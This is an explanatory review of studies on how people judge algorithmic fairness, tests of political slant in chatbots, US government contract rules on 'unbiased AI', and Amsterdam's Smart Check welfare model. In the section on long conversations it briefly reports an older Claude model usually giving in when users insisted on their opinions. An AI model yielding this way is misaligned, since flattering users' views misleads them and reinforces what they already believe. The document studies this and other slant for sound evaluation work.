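In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 Americans to rate three ways a lender could divide $50,000 between two applicants who each wanted the full amount. If the applicants' repayment rates were 70% and 40%, the lender could give everything to the first, give each $25,000, or divide the money in proportion to the rates, at about $31,800 and $18,200.

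Participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for all four pairs of repayment rates. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but the difference was unclear at 90% and 10% or 100% and 20%. The team calls the proportional split "calibrated fairness", but it has little to do with the calibration of COMPAS scores, so these ratings aren't evidence for Hedden's view.

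A second experiment with 1,800 people added the applicants' race. Participants still preferred the proportional split overall. When the repayment rates were far apart, they rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than an equal split, but only if that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues see some support for affirmative action in this result. Directly comparing the ratings when the better applicant was Black with those when they were not would be stronger evidence, because a difference can be clear in one case and unclear in the other by chance.

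### Interviews about hiring in Denmark

Surveys like these limit people to options the researchers chose. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) instead began by asking 40 people what fairness in hiring meant to them. The interviews concerned Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency whose software suggests candidates to its recruiters. They interviewed 10 recruiters, 16 other agency employees, 9 job seekers and 5 company representatives.

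Most participants described something close to individual fairness, in which equally qualified candidates have the same chance whatever their age, sex or origin. They did not all agree on what counts as a qualification. One employee in sales included personality, and another included fitting in with the company's culture. Several job seekers also wanted an explanation when they were rejected, and comparing acceptance rates would not show whether they got one.

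The interviewers then described a search for an IT manager in which all the top candidates were men, and asked how a recruiter could check a list of 20 candidates for fairness. People now talked more about groups. Many wanted the list to reflect each group's share of the *qualified* candidates, such as the share who were women. Only one person fully supported equal quotas.

This shift may be smaller than it looks. Suppose there are 25 qualified candidates, 5 of them women, and a recruiter picks 10 at random. Everyone has the same 40% chance, and on average two women will be picked, making up 20% of the list, which matches their share of the qualified pool. The individual and group standards therefore agree. A quota of five women would give every qualified woman a place but only a quarter of the qualified men. The random draw would produce an all-male list about 6% of the time, so one such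 list is weak evidence of bias, while a long run of them would be strong evidence.

The interviewers may also have prompted the shift. After asking interviewees for their own definitions, they read out one that described unfairness as software or recruiters performing differently for different groups. Of the 40 interviewees, 26 worked for the agency, so the results reflect the views of people who run hiring systems more than those of people who apply through them.

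### Choosing metrics for a credit system

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked people without AI training to make fairness decisions that engineers usually make. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a credit-rating program. They chose which of 20 recorded features the program should treat fairly, picked a fairness metric for each, and set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept. The team analysed the choices of 26 people and left out four others who thought fairness depended on using the right information, such as income and debts, rather than on how results compared across groups.

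On average, participants chose six features. The most common choices were sex and foreign-worker status (21 people each) and age (20), but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number. One participant called using this feature "nonsense". Engineers working with the same data often check only age, sex and foreign-worker status.

Participants paired a feature with a metric 128 times. The most popular metric, used in 31 pairings, required that changing only the feature, such as the applicant's age, not change the decision. Another 28 pairings used metrics that participants designed themselves, mostly by combining existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features, which fits contextualism better than the view that one metric is always right.

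Participants mostly set their limits below 6%, whereas developers often allow gaps of 10 or 20%. These limits are hard to interpret because participants were asked how much "unfairness" they would accept but weren't told the downsides of a stricter limit. A 5% gap between men's and women's approval rates also isn't comparable to changing 5% of individual decisions.

| Study | Participants | Task | Most popular answer |
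|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 200 online workers | Pick the more discriminatory algorithm | Demographic parity |
| Saxena and colleagues | 2,000 Americans online | Rate ways to divide a loan | Shares in proportion to repayment rates |
| Harrison and colleagues | 502 Americans online | Compare two flawed bail models | Equal false-positive rates over equal accuracy |
| Kaya and Bogers | 40 people involved in Danish hiring | Explain what fairness means | Equal chances for the equally qualified |
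| Luo and colleagues | 26 people without AI training | Choose metrics for credit ratings | The feature alone should not change the decision |

### Facts, wording and principles

The answers in the table don't necessarily reflect different principles. The Danish interviewees disagreed about the all-male list partly because some assumed the men were better qualified. Counting the qualified women would settle whether that was true, and people who agreed on the count might then also agree on whether the list was fair.

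In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how much such beliefs matter. They asked 85 people, most with some knowledge of machine learning, about a cancer-detection system for two races. In one example, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems: one 88% accurate for both races, one 83% accurate for both, and one 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

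When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, they preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate the system that kept the difference as the fairest. Their preference also depended on the reason for the difference. They preferred to keep it when the race with more training data had the lower accuracy, which a shortage of data couldn't explain. When the race with more data had the higher accuracy, they had no clear favourite.

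Beliefs about causes changed people's judgments, but they can't easily explain all of the results. A system that is 88% accurate for both races is better for Race B than the unequal system and no worse for Race A. Yet participants rated the unequal system slightly fairer on average, although the difference was statistically weak. Some may have taken "fair" to mean "true to the data", or doubted that the equally accurate system was possible. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models' results as a reference point.

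Facts can also change which inputs people consider fair. In earlier work that Harrison and colleagues describe, about a fifth of people thought a crime-prediction tool could fairly use race, but 42% did if doing so made the tool more accurate. Someone who changes their answer this way may have had the same principle all along, such as "use race only if it helps".

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, 2025) reports a disagreement that seems to be more about principle. Two experiments with 1,193 people compared algorithms for hiring and criminal justice that ignored group membership, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured privileged groups. People of all political views and races liked the algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured privileged groups, but they disagreed about those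 that favoured marginalised groups. Liberals and racial minorities rated these as highly as the neutral algorithms, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as the ones that favoured privileged groups.

Even this disagreement may not be purely about principle, since people also disagree about how much discrimination there has been and whether such algorithms would repair it. Self-interest may also matter. To isolate disagreement about principle, researchers could give everyone the same facts and ask them to judge without knowing which group they belonged to. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience also influence which information people think courts can fairly use in bail decisions.

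One person can also give fairness more weight in some settings than in others. *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, a 2026 survey, asked people to choose between a fairer system and a more private one, which made it harder for outsiders to infer facts about the groups in its training data. In a prison scenario, 73% favoured fairness, and 67% did in a job scenario, but 57% favoured privacy for mortgages.

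### Equity, equality and need across cultures

Psychologists distinguish three common rules for sharing. Equity gives people shares in proportion to their contributions, equality gives everyone the same amount, and need gives priority to those who need the most. Suppose Ana and Ben share a £120 bonus. Ana did twice as much of the work, and Ben has to buy £90 of medicine for his child. Equity gives Ana £80 and Ben £40, equality gives them £60 each, and need gives Ben at least £90.

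Dai and Xiao cite a stronger preference for equity in individualist cultures, which could reflect different principles or different circumstances. Where the state pays for medicine, Ben has no special need, so even someone who cares a great deal about need might divide the bonus equally. Researchers comparing countries have to hold such facts fixed before they can attribute the difference to values.

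A study of a single country can't show whether ideas of fairness differ between countries. Kaya and Bogers warn that their findings are specific to Denmark. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a survey in Bangladesh, mainly of university students, whose judgements depended on the harm they expected, their identity and how transparent the system was. These preliminary results are useful for designing systems in Bangladesh. But participants in the two studies answered different questions, so comparing the results doesn't show that the countries have different ideas of fairness.

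### From opinion to a standard

Srivastava and colleagues argue that, because algorithms affect people's lives, the most appropriate criterion is the one that matches people's idea of fairness. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that this assumes people are good judges of fairness and share one idea of it. Affirmative action is a counterexample to the second assumption, since Americans have argued about its fairness for decades. Lima's results support Cooper's objection. Srivastava and colleagues found similar answers among liberals and conservatives, but only about a fifth of their participants were conservative, so the comparison for each scenario relied on roughly 20 conservatives.

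Agreement among survey respondents doesn't show that they are right. People often defend majority opinion with a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A survey can't show which case applies, because that would require knowing the right answer. People who grew up with the same prejudice also don't judge independently, so surveying more of them makes the majority little more reliable.

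Majority opinion could instead matter because people have a right to a say in the rules they live under, whether or not they are good judges. This is a better argument for consulting the public, but it requires more than a quick survey. Voters can usually debate a proposal, suggest another and remove the people who carry it out, whereas Saxena and colleagues paid participants 20 cents to rate three options. Harrison and colleagues also asked whether people would prefer a human judge to either model, and found a significant preference for the judge in eight of the twelve versions. A survey that offered only the two models would have missed this. Harrison and colleagues doubt that surveys can settle the choice between criteria, and want developers to publish their decisions so that experts and the public can debate whether to use the model at all.

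### Preferences shaped by injustice

People who have lived with an injustice for a long time may come to accept it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. For example, a woman who has only seen men promoted might consider an all-male shortlist normal and tell a researcher that it is fair. Tong and colleagues suspect that their participants tend to judge from a reference point, which could have a similar effect if that reference point came from discrimination. Luo and colleagues likewise warn that adopting the most popular metrics would not protect people from biases that are widespread in society.

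This is a reason to examine people's answers, but a poor reason to ignore them, because an engineer could then dismiss any inconvenient opinion as the product of oppression. A fairer check is whether the woman still accepts the shortlist after she learns how many qualified women applied. Advantage shapes opinions too. One white participant in the bail study chose the model that was more accurate for white defendants because of his or her own race.

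Ignoring the people affected is also a moral choice, because engineers then pick the criterion by their own preferences, which also have a history. Cooper suggests giving more weight to the community that a decision affects most. Its members may know things that the engineers don't. For example, the people who objected to the telephone question gave the lender a reason to check whether the question improves predictions or just penalises people who keep their number private.

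Consulting the people affected won't always produce one answer. Defendants have most to fear from being wrongly refused bail, while people whom a released defendant might harm have more to fear from bail being wrongly granted. Some people belong to both groups. Asking both groups can show what harm each mistake would do, but the court still has to justify how it weighs those harms.

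## Political bias in chatbots: tests and government rules

Many people want chatbots to be politically neutral, but they disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. If someone asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, a chatbot could decline to answer, set out the arguments on each side, or report that most Americans support the death penalty. Supporters and opponents may disagree about which answer is slanted. Such questions are fairly common. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that politics, public policy and social issues make up about 5.75% of American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, though only about 0.01% include a request for advice on how to vote.

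### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. A moderate position between left and right is still a political position, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality also favours certain values, such as tolerance. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. The technical obstacles are that models learn from slanted text and from raters who have their own opinions, and that their answers vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

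Being unable to confirm neutrality doesn't make it impossible, and the argument about tolerance shows only that neutrality can't extend to everything. A football referee prefers fair play to cheating but can still be neutral between the teams. Fisher and colleagues themselves say that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. The lack of a neutral midpoint is a bigger problem. A referee knows which teams are playing, but a developer has to decide which views on the death penalty count as sides, and the midpoint depends on that decision.

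Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth pursuing because, as the philosopher Joseph Raz wrote, it "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | Response to the death-penalty question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts, such as which states have the penalty | The choice of facts can favour a side |
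| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The answer may still sway the user |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | Everyone may get the same slanted answer |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches the user's own politics | Users hear fewer opposing views |
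| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | A known bias can still influence people |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose between models with different leanings | Most current models lean the same way |

Some of the eight techniques have opposing aims, although the word "approximation" suggests that they all share one. Uniform neutrality gives a liberal and a conservative the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives them different ones, so a developer who gets closer to one moves away from the other. Fisher and colleagues advise developers to choose between techniques according to the context.

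They also tested four models, all now old, and measured how often each gave the response they considered best for each type of question. GPT-4o presented several reasonable views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side on 20.8% of them without labelling the answer as slanted, and Llama 3.3 did so on 8.1%. For questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they considered a direct answer best, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time.

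So the team counted an answer that gave several sides as a success for political opinions and as a failure for human rights. That is defensible, but the two categories overlap, since opponents of the death penalty often appeal to the Declaration's right to life. The team calls its choices subjective. The scores are also rough, because GPT-4o labelled all the responses, including its own, and when two people checked a small sample, agreement was only 75%.

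### Slant as users see it

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let users decide what counts as slanted. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The perceived lean varied by topic, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

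Both Republicans and Democrats saw a lean to the left, so the Republicans' own position to the right of the centre can't fully explain it. Both parties could still be wrong about a particular answer, because people may hear a claim as partisan if they associate it with the Democrats, even when it is true.

This measure also depends on where Americans think the middle is. In Denmark, which has no death penalty, opposing it would hardly mark a chatbot as left-wing. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes how Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave models a questionnaire that a Danish news outlet had used to match voters with candidates in the 2022 election. The models scored in the centre or to the left of it, and favoured certain parties when asked whom to vote for. This suggests that the lean doesn't come only from American categories, though the American and Danish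 scales aren't interchangeable.

Users' judgements can also guide efforts to reduce slant. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. Hall says people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's views. But Fisher and colleagues cite other research in which people preferred models that reinforced their opinions. Both findings could be true if people value balance when rating answers for a study but enjoy agreement when using a chatbot themselves.

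### One side or both

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a different test that The Washington Post ran using Westwood and Hall's questions. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter recorded whether the answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. By this standard, an answer that includes both is balanced, regardless of how users perceive it.

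The table combines Schaul's figures with those in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. OpenAI's model gave an exclusively right-leaning answer to only one of 30 questions, or about 3%.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Left only minus right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | about 3% | about 17% | about 77 points |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 points |
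| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 points |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 points |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 points |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 points |

Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social media site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning answers far more often than right-leaning ones. A developer's stated aim is therefore poor evidence of how its model behaves.

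Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced. They tie in the last column, but Gemini usually gives both sides in the same answer, whereas Grok often gives one side on one question and the other side on the next. Similarly, a newspaper could be balanced because every article quotes both parties, or because it employs equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing columnists. The second kind of balance does little for someone who reads only one columnist. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok gave only a right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched the public stance of its owner, Elon Musk.

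Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people rarely use Claude this way and that it normally has more room for context. The Post had asked each question five times and found the shares fairly stable. The word limit probably made one-sided answers more likely, and an instruction not to write in the first person ruled out replies such as "I don't take sides on this". But Gemini got the same instructions and gave both sides 93% of the time, so the instructions don't fully explain the other models' results.

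When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, Gemini gave arguments for and against. No other model offered an argument for conquest. This made Gemini the only balanced model on the question by the Post's measure, though many people would consider its answer worse than a one-sided one. A developer who trained other models for a higher score would teach them to argue both sides of this question too.

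### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. Another model scores the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering legitimate views unequally, and refusing to answer without a good reason. OpenAI's earlier models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models then in use scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

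OpenAI measures political bias against its own standard. Its staff wrote example answers to illustrate the company's rules and used them to refine the scoring, but even those answers didn't score zero for bias. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1 in 20 responses were political, the estimate would mean that less than 0.2% of political responses show signs of bias. If 1 in 200 were, it would mean less than 2%.

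Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a symmetry test. A model gets two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one for an essay defending Republican health policy and another for one defending Democratic health policy. A grading model checks whether the responses are equally detailed, engaged and well supported by evidence. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual background instructions but Gemini and GPT-5 without any, and notes that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

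In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site also tested Sonnet and Haiku on 36 pairs of mirrored prompts it wrote itself, and a judge from another company found them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. That is consistent with Anthropic's figure, but the test is too small to confirm it. A model that was even-handed only 92% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts.

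Both companies use language models as graders, which makes large tests affordable. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% agreement among human graders in a similar evaluation, but both models could misplace the political centre in the same way. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised far-left content 19.2% of the time and far-right content only 2.0% of the time. A grader with those weaknesses could miss a real slant or report one that isn't there.

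### Passing one test and failing another

In Anthropic's 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but only 35% of its responses acknowledged the opposing view. For Grok 4, the figures were 96% and 34%. A model can score high on even-handedness while often leaving out opposing views, because the test included requests for persuasive essays, and it can write equally good one-sided essays for both parties.

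The same difference helps explain why Claude did so much worse on the Post's test than on Anthropic's. In the Post's test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in only 57% of its answers, though it falls between the versions that scored 95% and 99% on Anthropic's test. A model that writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, but says "abolish it" whenever someone asks an open question, would pass the paired test and fail the Post's. A model could also pass the Post's test by answering open questions with both sides, yet fail the paired test by writing a strong essay for abolition and a weak one against it.

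| Test | What counts as neutral | How a flawed model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Users' perceptions | People from both parties see no lean | By stating a falsehood that sounds balanced |
| One side or both | Each answer includes left and right positions | By giving a weak argument for one of the sides |
| Paired requests | Both sides get equally good help | By taking the same side on every open question |
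| OpenAI's five faults | The grader finds none of the faults | By omitting a view that the grader wrongly considers illegitimate |

None of these tests involves a long conversation. In the study by Vishwarupe and colleagues, an older Claude model usually gave in when users insisted on their opinions. If it gives in equally often to liberals and conservatives, it may look symmetrical even as it reinforces what each user already believes. OpenAI would count this as a fault, while Fisher and colleagues would call it reflective neutrality.

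Users, the Post and Anthropic's grader all rated Gemini models the most neutral, even though the three tests assume different standards. This agreement is better evidence than any single score, although the Post borrowed its questions from the user study. OpenAI's models did worse than Gemini in all three tests. So people who disagree about the right test can still agree on some comparisons between models, though not on whether Grok is balanced.

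### Questions with a factual answer

Balance is the wrong target when one side is mistaken about a fact. If a user asks which day an election takes place, a chatbot should give the correct date rather than offer two dates to please two parties. Fisher and colleagues therefore wanted direct answers to questions about voting. Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate on every topic, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Hall similarly distinguishes questions such as the speed of light from most political questions, where people have to add their values to the facts.

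Accurate answers can look politically biased. Suppose a test contains ten factual claims popular on the left, of which eight are true, and ten popular on the right, of which five are true. A perfectly accurate model would agree with the left eight times and the right five times. Forcing it to agree equally often would make it answer some claims incorrectly. With different claims, an accurate model could agree with the right more often, so an unequal total isn't enough to show bias unless someone has checked which claims are true.

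This defence doesn't cover much of what the Post found. OpenAI's model endorsed single-payer health care and higher taxes on the wealthy. Facts about costs and revenue are relevant to both policies, but they don't determine how much a government should redistribute. Many questions involve both facts and values. On the death penalty, a chatbot could state how many people were sentenced to death and later exonerated by the courts, if the records are good, and then explain that people disagree about whether any risk of executing an innocent person is acceptable. It shouldn't present a false number as a reasonable alternative to the true one.

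Developers still have to decide which questions are settled, and that is often disputed too. Fisher and colleagues give the example of whether human activity causes climate change, where a rule for sorting questions could lead the model either to answer plainly or to list different views. The scientific evidence should decide that case, even if voters are divided. Chatbots also make factual errors that adding the other party's view would not correct. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

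### From executive order to contract clause

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that told US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, the second principle forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements.

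The order applies to the government as a customer. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace. One reason for caution, Fisher and colleagues explain, is that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. But a large customer can influence the model everyone gets if companies find it cheaper to build one than two.

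The order did not specify how to measure bias. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall complains that the administration hadn't explained how to define or measure ideological bias, in effect leaving technology executives to decide. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). The memo directed vendors to measure and disclose political bias (Washington Examiner, *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*), and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. A vendor could then choose whichever test suits its model. For example, Anthropic could report 99% on its own test, while a critic could cite the Post's 57% for an earlier model.

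The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies, turned the principles into contract terms. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, required "a neutral, nonpartisan tool" that didn't favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". GSA published a revised draft in June and the final version at the end of September. The final version took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) quotes the final version's main terms in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

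| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | Neutral and nonpartisan, with no intentional ideological judgements | Most of this wording is gone |
| Government testing | Allowed, including for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" | Still allowed, in the same words |
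| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing a model after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | At most 25% of the order's value |

The March draft would have failed a symmetry test because it named a set of ideas associated with the left as dogma and none associated with the right. Most models leaned left in the tests, which is a fair reason to look for left-wing slant first, but it doesn't justify leaving out right-wing slant, particularly since Grok gave exclusively right-leaning answers to a third of the Post's questions.

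The final wording focuses on factual accuracy, which is easier to check than neutrality. But the government can still test for political bias and suspend a model. Vendors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases biased output. Suppose an update makes a model present both sides more often, but also makes its essays for conservatives weaker than its essays for liberals. The Post's measure would show less bias and Anthropic's would show more. The vendor can't know whether it must report the update until someone chooses which measure to use.

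The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance keeps the older standard, the unbiased AI principles, although the executive order allows exceptions for national security systems. A company that sells the same model to a civilian agency and to the military may therefore face two definitions of "unbiased".

### Decree, negotiation or both

The government set its standard partly by decree. The president issued the two principles, and the budget office told agencies to apply them. The GSA then invited comments on how to write them into contracts. It first allowed two weeks for comments, outside the usual process for making regulations, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). It later extended the deadline and held a second round in the summer, which drew more than 75 comments.

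The comments probably influenced the final clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major concerns, including about the "unbiased AI principles". Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the final clause includes changes industry groups had requested. Still, the agency decided which requests to accept, and commenters could negotiate over the wording of the clause but not over the executive order behind it.

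Companies also had advantages that most people lack: lawyers who follow procurement notices and the ability to refuse to sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) came from an association whose members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts. But vendors did not write all the influential comments. The final definition of information about the government's use of AI resembles a suggestion by Jessica Tillipman, a law academic at George Washington University. People who ask a federal agency's chatbot about a benefit also have an interest in whether its answers are slanted, but they are unlikely to have heard of the clause.

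Buyers and sellers can reasonably negotiate who pays to remove a faulty model, but their agreement is a weaker reason for anyone else to accept their idea of political neutrality, especially when one side is a government run by politicians. A more representative process could have asked people from both political parties to judge sample answers, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did, and had experts check the factual ones separately. Officials would still have had to decide what to do where the public and the experts disagreed.

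The GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that lasts until the agency withdraws it or adopts a formal regulation. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says formal rulemaking will follow, and the GSA has said this will include another public comment period.

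## Negotiated fairness standards in public services and law

A negotiated standard gets its authority from an agreement among the people it affects, or their representatives, so nobody has to prove that it is the only correct one. Officials and vendors negotiated parts of the US contract terms on biased AI. A city and a food charity have tried something similar with people more directly affected. Employment law also contains older standards that began as compromises.

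### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can request bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefit claims but not gender, nationality or age.

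The city also had to decide what would count as fair. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives results for the first version of the algorithm on four definitions of fairness.

| Definition | What it measures | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of the whole group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
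| False-positive share | Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | Share of people with sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the false-positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm people, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate (100% minus precision) as too focused on efficiency.

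Equal false-positive shares don't protect everyone with a sound application equally, though. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications had problems, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each whole group, non-Dutch people with sound applications would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch people. Someone who cares most about protecting people with sound applications would have preferred to equalize the false-positive rate, which is the share of sound applications that are flagged.

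In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, and complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and some other variables, then carried on. The objection about proportionality remained, because even a model with perfectly equal error rates would have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of fraudulent applications.

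In May 2022 the team tested the first version on recent applications. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

The team then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases with real problems if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. It did the reverse for cases without problems. This almost closed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city hadn't measured. Lighthouse calls the trade-off between wrongful flags and precision mathematically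 guaranteed, but the theorems concern exact equality, and a more accurate model might have narrowed both gaps.

Between spring and August 2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city says the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts could be right. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the difference would be 22%, but chance alone would produce one at least that large nearly one time in five. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on performance. The city reports fewer false positives than under the old method, while Lighthouse found that investigations increased and their success rate barely improved.

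Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. The city promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by the time Pulitzer Center published the story in June 2025.

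### A food charity's shared algorithm

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved in a charity build the rule for allocating its donations. The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, finds recipients for surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Giving more to the neediest organisations could mean longer drives, and the staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance.

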